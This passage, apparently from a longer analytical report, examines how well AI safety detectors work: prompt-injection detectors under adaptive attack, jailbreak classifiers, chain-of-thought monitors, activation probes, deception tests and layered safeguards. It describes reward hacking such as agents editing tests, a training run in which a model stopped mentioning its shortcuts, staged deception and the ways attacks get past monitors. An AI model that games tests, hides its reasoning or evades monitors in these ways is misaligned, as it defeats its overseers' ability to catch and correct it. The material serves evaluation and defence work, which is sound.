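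PIGuard is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead, since it stopped every fixed attack but only 29% of the adaptive ones. It was also the most resistant of the four detectors, but with it in place the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a detector. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such detectors would remain resistant if they were tuned to an acceptable false alarm rate.

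The results also depended on the agent's model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector and in 49% to 81% with one. With only 80 scenarios, a difference of a few percentage points may be due to chance, but PIGuard's reduction to 49% is too large to dismiss as chance.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat 40 challenges. The contestants could watch the agent's actions but did not know which defences it had, if any. Together they beat every challenge. In 29 scenarios that the program had also attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had one run. The best person who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

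With PromptGuard in place, between 1% and 24% of the contestants' submissions succeeded, depending on the agent's model. These rates were often higher than those without PromptGuard, probably because different people entered different challenges and some submitted far more than others. The rates are a poor measure of the detector, but they show why a maker should say whether a published rate refers to single attempts or to determined attackers.

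The paper calls detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Combining several detectors did not stop the adaptive attacks.

### The Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers have a much stronger record. They screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a contest with cash rewards found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

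Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. The second design in the table reads each answer together with the request that led to it, the third adds a smaller classifier that screens all traffic first, and the fourth uses a probe for the first screening. The researchers asked testers to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

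| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

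Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and the one high-risk attack they found took 30 hours to discover. The design adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. Its refusal rate is far below the original system's 0.38%, but the researchers' own version of the first design had already reduced the rate to 0.073%.

The cost savings are clear, but the evidence that the final design is harder to break than the first is weaker than it looks in the table. If both designs were equally easy to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final one about 15% of the time. The zero for the third design covers only the contest, and experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

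In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that an automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, which had failed completely only once in more than 3,700 hours of human testing. The attacker needed to see only whether the system blocked an input. Even that much testing covered only the attacks that people had thought of by then.

An attack that gets past a detector may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the first design affected a Claude model's answers to difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. A detector can therefore reduce the harm from a jailbreak it fails to stop, if every method that gets past it also makes the model less competent. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that other methods might reduce accuracy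 less.

Anthropic extended this approach to cyberattacks and to most biology and chemistry when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reports that an outside contest produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. On average, the classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%, which counted single requests on a narrower range of subjects, but users will probably notice the newer classifiers more often. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

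People can disagree about whether someone has broken a system. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after the model's release and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. Anthropic has since pointed out that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It has proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks, which has five levels according to SecurityBrief UK.

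An independent test supports the view that Fable 5 is hard to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an automated attack on all the safeguards of four leading models, including refusal training and detectors. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 each, and breaking Grok's safeguards against cyberattacks cost $24.

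The success rates for the injection detectors and for Anthropic's classifiers measure different things. The program that attacked PIGuard needed one success in each scenario, while Anthropic's testers needed one method that worked on most of eight questions. By the first standard, a single forbidden answer would have counted as breaking Anthropic's classifiers. Effort is a better basis for comparison, and it still differs widely, from a few dozen automated queries against PIGuard to 30 hours of a person's work against Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's classifiers also have a narrower job, and the final design can use the model's internal activations, whereas at least three of the four injection detectors are small classifiers that process only text.

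### How hard real attackers try

To find out whether a defence works at all, Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume that the attacker knows the system and has plenty of computing power, as is customary in computer security. Ordinary attackers don't have 800 tries and a view of the detector's score. Adaptive tests are therefore a sensible way to check whether a detector can serve as a security boundary, but they don't predict how many attacks it will miss in ordinary use.

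The objection is partly valid for injections, because someone who hides an instruction on a web page usually can't see how a stranger's detector scored it. But anyone can download a free detector and practise on a private copy, and the contestants succeeded without seeing a score. Someone attempting a jailbreak can see whether the chatbot refuses, but risks losing their account. The provider can look for patterns across many requests, and Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days partly to do this. Its stated goal is to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely.

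There is much less published evidence about what real attackers do than about what testers can do. Many of the jailbreaks that people share online are crude by current standards. Of the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues tried, only about 8% worked on Llama 3 with no detector. But people with a jailbreak that still works have a reason to keep it private, so public collections probably make attackers look less skilled than they are. Searches for attacks have a similar bias. For example, Google's search of web pages for injections started from popular attack phrases, so it would have missed any with unusual wording.

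Attackers don't all need to be skilled, because thousands of people can copy a jailbreak that one person finds. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and took some components of its attacks from public forums and code collections, where it estimates a person could find them in about 15 minutes. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as this attacker. FAR.AI also expects attackers to try several other models when one refuses, so a strong detector on one chatbot may only shift attacks to other chatbots.

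Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Attackers may therefore use crude methods today partly because many systems have taken little effort to jailbreak, and a detector's hit rate on last year's traffic probably overstates how well it will catch newer attacks.

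### What stopping crude attacks is worth

A detector can stop most attacks but prevent a much smaller share of the damage. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 attacks are crude and ten come from people who adapt their methods, and that each adapted attack would do 100 times as much damage as a crude one. A detector that stops 92% of the crude attacks and 10% of the adapted ones stops 91% of all attacks but prevents only about half of the damage.

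Even that estimate assumes that every attack would have succeeded without the detector. If the model resisted the crude attacks as well as Llama 3 resisted the jailbreaks from the web, while the other ten all succeeded against it, the detector would prevent only about 16% of the damage. As with human reviewers, the overlap reduces the detector's benefit, because the model would have resisted many of the attacks it catches. A detector therefore adds most to a model that is easy to fool.

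A detector can also help to identify attackers and slow down the skilled ones, but these benefits have to outweigh the harm from its false alarms. The fixed injection never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, and installing PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%. An operator who expected only that attack would therefore have been better off without PIGuard. It did cut the success rate of adaptive attackers from 75% to 49%, so an operator who expected them would have had to decide whether that reduction was worth the lost work.

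## Laboratory tests of detectors for model misbehaviour

People who test a jailbreak classifier know which texts are attacks because they wrote or collected them. Detectors of misbehaviour by the model itself are harder to test, because the testers must first establish that the model misbehaved. Some of these detectors, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, judge what an agent does. Others look for signs of misbehaviour in how the model arrives at its actions. Reasoning monitors read the notes a model writes while it works, and activation probes read the numbers it computes. Researchers who work on these two kinds of detector call both fragile.

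### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. To build a monitor, a developer prompts another language model with a description of the misbehaviour to look for. The monitor receives the task, the chain of thought and usually the actions that followed, and returns a verdict or a score. If it flags misbehaviour, the system can block the action, have the reasoning model try again or send the case to a person.

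A monitor can be less capable than the model it watches. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to watch the stronger o3-mini for reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it exploits a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might edit a program's tests so that they always pass. Monitoring the chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

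Reasoning models sometimes write down evidence of their own misbehaviour. Models caught cheating have written "Let's hack", and one that fell for a prompt injection wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that the main training of a reasoning model rewards the final result, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. This training discourages bad intentions in the answer but puts no direct pressure on the model to keep them out of its reasoning.

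On hard tasks, a model may also need to write out its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to go through the chain of thought. On easier tasks, the model only tends to write its reasoning down, without needing to, and this tendency can change.

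Korbak and colleagues caution that a model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Some harmful acts also need hardly any reasoning, as when an agent deletes a folder with a single command. They say that monitoring such tasks can catch some misbehaviour but is not strong evidence of safety, and they warn developers against creating a "false sense of safety".

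The paper also lists changes that could make the monitors worse. With much more training on results alone, the model's written reasoning could drift away from readable English. Rewarding the reasoning for being short or inoffensive could stop it from reflecting how the model reached its answer. Even training the final answers to look good could affect the reasoning, because much the same network writes both. New designs might let a model reason at length without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems they saw in it, but companies might then feel pressure to make it look safe.

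### A penalty that removed the evidence

Google described a case of this kind in October 2026. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026) cited the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

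The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

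A monitor that relies on such mentions would miss at least these percentages of shortcuts. Its best possible hit rate fell from about 89% to 64% in a single run. The number of silent shortcuts probably grew even faster than their share. If the 26% increase reflects a real increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging the run by its vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

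A model can avoid a penalty of this sort by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. If the shortcut still earns a reward, the model gains more by using it without mentioning it. The same problem arises whenever developers train a model against a weak detector, because the training rewards misbehaviour that the detector misses as well as good behaviour. A fall in flags after such training is therefore not evidence that the misbehaviour has become rarer.

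This was one small run, and the count of shortcuts depends on features that only tend to accompany cheating. However, Google also examined a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, and the model mentioned hacking about as much at the end as at the beginning. This supports the explanation that the penalty, rather than ordinary training, changed what the model wrote.

### Whether the reasoning will stay readable

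Several groups have since tried to measure how reliable a model's written reasoning is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a prompt that lets any capable language model grade a chain of thought for legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). The test takes little enough computing to run on every new model, but an explanation that is clear and seems complete can still leave out what actually drove the model's behaviour.

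OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used two other indirect measures: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training could do more without writing, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

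A weakness of this kind can go unnoticed for months. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark that revealed it didn't exist yet. A monitor's maker could have published accurate test results at the time and still omitted a good reason to doubt them.

New model designs may be a more immediate problem. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the step-by-step reasoning that most reasoning models use. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish tests of monitorability with each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, which reports separate tests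 under ordinary and adversarial conditions and includes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) is less confident about the longer term and argues for preparing to lose this kind of monitoring, although the team has invested heavily in it.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model to be monitorable improved monitoring in several settings, including for models where monitoring had already got worse. The paper separates three ways a monitor can fail: the chain of thought may lack the necessary information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may misjudge a clear text. A better monitor solves only the last problem. The silent shortcuts in Google's run are an example of missing information, which the paper treats as particularly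 serious. It remains unclear how well the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion.

### Probes when the input changes

A probe scores a model's internal activations rather than the text it writes. To build one, researchers collect texts of two kinds, such as harmful and harmless requests, and label each. They run the model on every text and record its activations at one layer, often near the middle. A program then adjusts the probe's weights until its scores separate the two kinds as well as possible. Researchers use other labelled texts to choose a threshold score for flagging a text.

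The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini look for users who want help with cyberattacks, not for misbehaviour by the model. They are still a useful test of the method, because security experts can read a request and decide whether it is harmful. The table compares three probes with a language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All figures are percentages, and each detector kept the same settings throughout.

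| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 38.5 | 82.1 |
| Probe that the researchers selected | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
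| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The averaging probe missed one in seven short attacks and nearly all long ones. The long prompts were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Suppose the probe flags any prompt whose average token score is above zero, and that ten tokens of a harmful request each score 5 while every other token scores −0.1. The average is 0.41 in a 100-token prompt, which the probe flags, but stays close to −0.1 in a 900,000-token prompt, which it misses.

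A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem but can flag very long harmless prompts, because any of their hundreds of thousands of tokens might score high by accident. One such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of an isolated token, but a short harmful passage still stands out. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but training cost 22 times as much.

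This redesign largely solved the problem of length, but other changes in the input still led to misses. The selected probe missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten once. The language-model judge did better on both but cost far more to run. The researchers deliberately accepted some of the probe's misses when they set its threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

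The selected probe's miss rate ranged from 3% to 42% on these tests alone, so no single figure could describe it. Someone who tested the averaging probe only on short prompts could truthfully have published a miss rate of 14%, but a customer who used it to scan whole code collections would have had almost no protection. In this case, the testers knew which requests were harmful.

### Staged deception

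Researchers can build a probe for deception in the same way, using activations from a model's honest and deceptive statements. They most want to catch strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a safety test so that its developers release it. Nobody has a large collection of confirmed cases, so researchers stage them.

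One staged test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in 2025 has the model play a stock-trading bot called Alpha. The model receives an insider tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it makes the trade anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The testers know it did, so they can label a denial as deceptive and see whether a detector flags it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether such a label is correct, because the prompt told the model to play a character and an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving anyone. In another scenario, from the MASK tests, a secret agent has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false reassurance, but also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel.

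Smith and colleagues also asked four Google models whether prompts from MASK looked like ones they would meet in real use. The larger, newer models judged most of them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess each prompt writer's job, it very often named an AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but seldom for the real ones. The questions may have led the model to treat the prompts as artificial, so the results don't prove that it recognised the scenarios as artificial while acting in them.

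A false statement may also be little more than a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player, who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, with a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and its behaviour seems closer to the dog's. A detector that flags every such answer might still miss a planned lie, because the two kinds of falsehood may have little in common inside the model.

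In other cases the model may not be lying. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. They think the instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself. By contrast, a model playing a character from MASK almost always returned to its own identity when told it could stop. A tester who labelled both as lies would be grouping two different behaviours together.

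Wrong labels can make a detector's error rates look too high or too low. If half of the examples labelled as lies in a test are play-acting, a detector that correctly ignores play-acting will appear to miss at least 50% of lies. A detector that responds only to play-acting could get the same score by flagging that half, yet catch no lies in real use.

One way to get better labels is to count a case as deceptive only if the model's reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models but incomplete, since it labels all unstated deception as honest. Suppose a model deceives its users 100 times and states the intention in 60 of these cases. A detector that flags 57 of those 60 and none of the other 40 would have a measured hit rate of 95% but a true hit rate of 57%. A better detector that also flagged the other 40 would appear to have raised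 40 false alarms.

Smith and colleagues reach similar conclusions about the other remedies. Researchers can train a model to hold a false belief or to lie, but they then have to find out whether it really holds the belief. They can also look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but identifying them still requires knowing what the model believes. A probe trained on simple staged lies might still work well on real plots, but nobody can check this without confirmed examples. A company would need good evidence before it delayed a release because of a probe's warning.

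Testers have more evidence to use when a model acts in the world. If a coding agent edits the tests and then reports that it has fixed the bug, its actions contradict its report, and a tester can count the case without settling why the agent did it. Google could similarly estimate the silent shortcuts in its training run because they left traces in the model's solutions. Smith and colleagues suggest that specific behaviours like these may be a more practical target for detectors than deception in general, though success at detecting them would provide little evidence about strategic deception.

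### What a maker can say without a miss rate

A maker who doesn't know how often a detector misses misbehaviour can still publish useful facts about it. The clearest is a result for a named behaviour in a described test. For example, the maker might report that a monitor flagged 46 of 50 staged cases in which a coding agent edited its own tests (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 97%). That result would not support the much broader claim that the monitor "detects deception 92% of the time".

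Confirmed cases from real use are more persuasive than staged ones, but a few prove little. If a detector flagged all five known cases, its miss rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. With no misses in 20 cases, the upper limit is 14%, and it takes about 300 cases without a miss to bring it down to 1%. These limits assume that the known cases are typical, but people confirm the cases that are easiest to find, often because the model wrote down what it was doing. Those are probably the easiest for a monitor to catch too.

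The maker can also publish the share of ordinary traffic that the detector flags, which requires no labels. If a monitor flags 0.5% of sessions, at most 0.5% of sessions are false alarms. When misbehaviour is rare, this share is also close to the false alarm rate. It does not measure how often the detector misses misbehaviour.

A statement of a detector's reliability should give separate results for each kind of input, as in the tests of the Gemini probes, and list the kinds that nobody has tested. It should also name the model version, because a probe's weights fit one model's activations and a new version may write its reasoning differently. For a reasoning monitor, users should know whether training has penalised anything in the reasoning, even by accident.

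The detector's maker should state that the miss rate in real use is unknown. Users need that rate to calculate how much of their own checking they can give up before the detector does more harm than good. Without it, they can safely use flags only as extra cases to examine, while still checking everything they checked before.

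## Tests of layered defences

Developers who know that every detector misses some attacks often install several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both.

The calculation goes wrong if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be their miss rates and *r* the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the detectors miss exactly the same attacks. The share of attacks that get past both is

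*m*₁·*m*₂ + *r*·√(*m*₁·(1 − *m*₁)·*m*₂·(1 − *m*₂))

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1% plus 4.5%, so 5.5% of attacks get past both. The second detector catches 90% of all attacks but only 45% of those the first one missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the formula to safeguards against jailbreaks. They point out that security advice routinely recommends layers, although nobody had measured whether such safeguards fail on different inputs.

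If one flag is enough to block a text, a second detector should not let more attacks through, but it can add false alarms. When each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, the pair wrongly flags between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. A system can instead block only what both detectors flag, as Anthropic's two-stage screening does. This reduces false alarms, but an attack gets through if either detector misses it. If each detector misses 10% of attacks, independently of the other, 19% of attacks get through.

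### Why detectors miss the same attacks

Detectors trained on similar collections of attacks tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose nine attacks in ten resemble what both detectors saw in training, and each detector misses 2% of these familiar attacks and 82% of the unfamiliar ones. Each then misses 10% of all attacks. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 6.8% of all attacks get past both detectors, and nearly all of those are unfamiliar.

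Developing the detectors separately may not solve this. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 versions that people at two universities had written separately from one specification.

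Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. They also concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent such joint failures. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

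Language models also make many of the same mistakes as each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. Kohli calculates that the nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones.

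Some of those errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The models were also wrong on about 30% of the pairs, so the figures don't transfer directly to attack detectors. But they suggest that agreement among several language-model judges is much weaker evidence than the number of judges implies.

Choosing models from different companies may help less than the drop in error correlation suggests. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes probes trained inside 15 open models to tell true claims from false ones. With one type of probe, the correlation between two probes' errors was 0.36 when their models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell,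 but the share rose slightly.

For two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Reducing each detector's miss rate to 8% at the original correlation also reduces it to 3.3%. A buyer may therefore do as well to look for a slightly more accurate second detector as for one whose misses are less correlated with the first's.

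With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs of layers are not enough to predict how often all the layers fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

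A detector and the model it protects can fail more or less independently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two production injection detectors. The attacks they missed succeeded against the models 39% to 44% of the time, and the attacks they caught would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. In this case, multiplying the detector's miss rate by the model's failure rate would give roughly the share of attacks that get past both.

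### Seven safeguards around one chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model chosen because it is easy to attack. The safeguards included a guard model (a language model trained to classify requests and answers), a perplexity-style filter, two probes and an instruction that encouraged the chatbot to refuse. In three separate runs, an automated attacker with information about which defence it faced tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The researchers also sent 100 harmless requests.

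| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |
| Best safeguard other than the guard model | 65% | 20% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model more than tripled the false refusals, while the improvement in security was small enough that it could be due to chance. Without the guard model, the six together did somewhat better than the best of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member.

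Testing the safeguards separately made the combination look better than it was. Attacks on the six-layer system succeeded 57% of the time, though only 47% had got past every safeguard when each was tested alone. The assembled system refused 83% of harmless requests, while the seven safeguards tested separately had refused 60% between them. It refused 23 harmless requests that no single safeguard had refused, because some safeguards change the prompt or the chatbot's instructions and these changes interact.

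Most of the overlap between the safeguards' failures arose because some requests were easy to get answered whatever the defence. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the association between the failures of the six weaker safeguards. No pair of safeguards clearly failed together more often than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded together.

A newer chatbot with better safeguards might give different results. On Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests more readily, attacks on the six-layer system succeeded only 6% of the time, though the rate predicted from separate tests was 1%. Results also depend on the attack. A different automated attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past Vicuna's guard model 19% of the time instead of 3%. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time against a pipeline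 that had stopped every earlier test attack on the same dataset.

### Google's defences for Gemini

Google has published a more encouraging example of two layers working together. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions hidden in retrieved content could make an agent send out a user's private information. They tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0, one at a time, first against attacks prepared for the unprotected model and then against attacks adapted to each defence. The adapted attacks did at least as well as the earlier ones in 16 of 24 comparisons.

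Most of the defences helped only modestly. With a perplexity filter set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A warning after the retrieved content that told the model not to reveal private information worked much better.

Google also used adversarial training for Gemini 2.5, training the model on examples of attacks and the responses it should give. The table shows how often one adaptive attack method put a user's passport number into a calendar event.

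| Defence | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.0 | 100% |
| Warning | Gemini 2.0 | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training | Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% |
| Warning and adversarial training | Gemini 2.5 | 6.2% |

The training by itself made little difference in this scenario, though it helped more when the attacker used email. If the two layers had worked independently, the attack would have succeeded against both about 10% of the time (94.6% of 10.8%). The actual rate was 6.2%, which suggests that layers can reinforce each other as well as overlap. But the model changed along with the defence, and Gemini 2.5 may follow warnings better. Shi and colleagues note that the warning could interfere when a user wants the agent to share private data.

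Testing with a fixed set of attacks would have made the training look much more effective. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

### Switching one mechanism on or off

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether each security setting in a coding agent adds protection. They studied six harnesses, the programs that give a model its context, run its commands and decide which actions need approval. They hid attacks in 23 programming tasks, switched one mechanism on or off at a time and kept the other settings fixed. Every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2.

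The table shows most of the results. Attack success is the share of checks that found an effect the attacker wanted, such as a stolen file, and task success is the share of checks on the user's task that passed.

| Mechanism | Products compared | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Task success, off | Task success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | 1 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
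| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |

The injection filter reduced the number of successful attack checks from 16 to 14 out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The filter looks for explicit injection phrases, so the result also depends on how the testers worded their attacks.

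The effect of path restriction, which limits the files an agent can read or change, depended on the product. It cut attack success from 100% to zero in OpenAI's Codex CLI, but in Claude Code the rate was 97.5% with or without it. Gemini CLI would not start when the testers marked a project as untrusted, which blocked every attack but also prevented any work on the project.

Automatic approval, which skips permission checks, weakened security. When it was off, a separate language model reviewed the agent's requests and could block them, so the comparison shows the effect of a detector. Attack success was 66 percentage points lower with the reviewer than without it, and task success was also 18 points lower because the reviewer refused some legitimate actions. In Claude Code, however, automatic approval raised attack success from 43% to 100% without improving task success.

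The list of forbidden commands is also a detector, a simple pattern rule applied to actions. It stopped nearly all the attacks and improved task success, partly because some attacks had spoiled the work by copying secret keys into a report. But the attacks in this benchmark did not adapt to the defences. Zhu and colleagues also wrote two to four separate tasks for each mechanism, so the table can't be used to rank the mechanisms. It also doesn't show how they would perform together.

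### Another detector or a boundary

A developer dissatisfied with one detector can add another or remove one of the agent's permissions. An agent without network access cannot send files to a stranger, however convincing the instructions it reads. This kind of restriction doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so there is little reason for it to fail in the same cases as a detector.

Removing a permission can also prevent legitimate work. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, network isolation reduced task success by 24.5 points, but nearly all the failed checks were for tasks that needed the network, and results on local code were almost unchanged. Isolation may therefore make a project impossible if it depends on the network, while having little effect on other projects.

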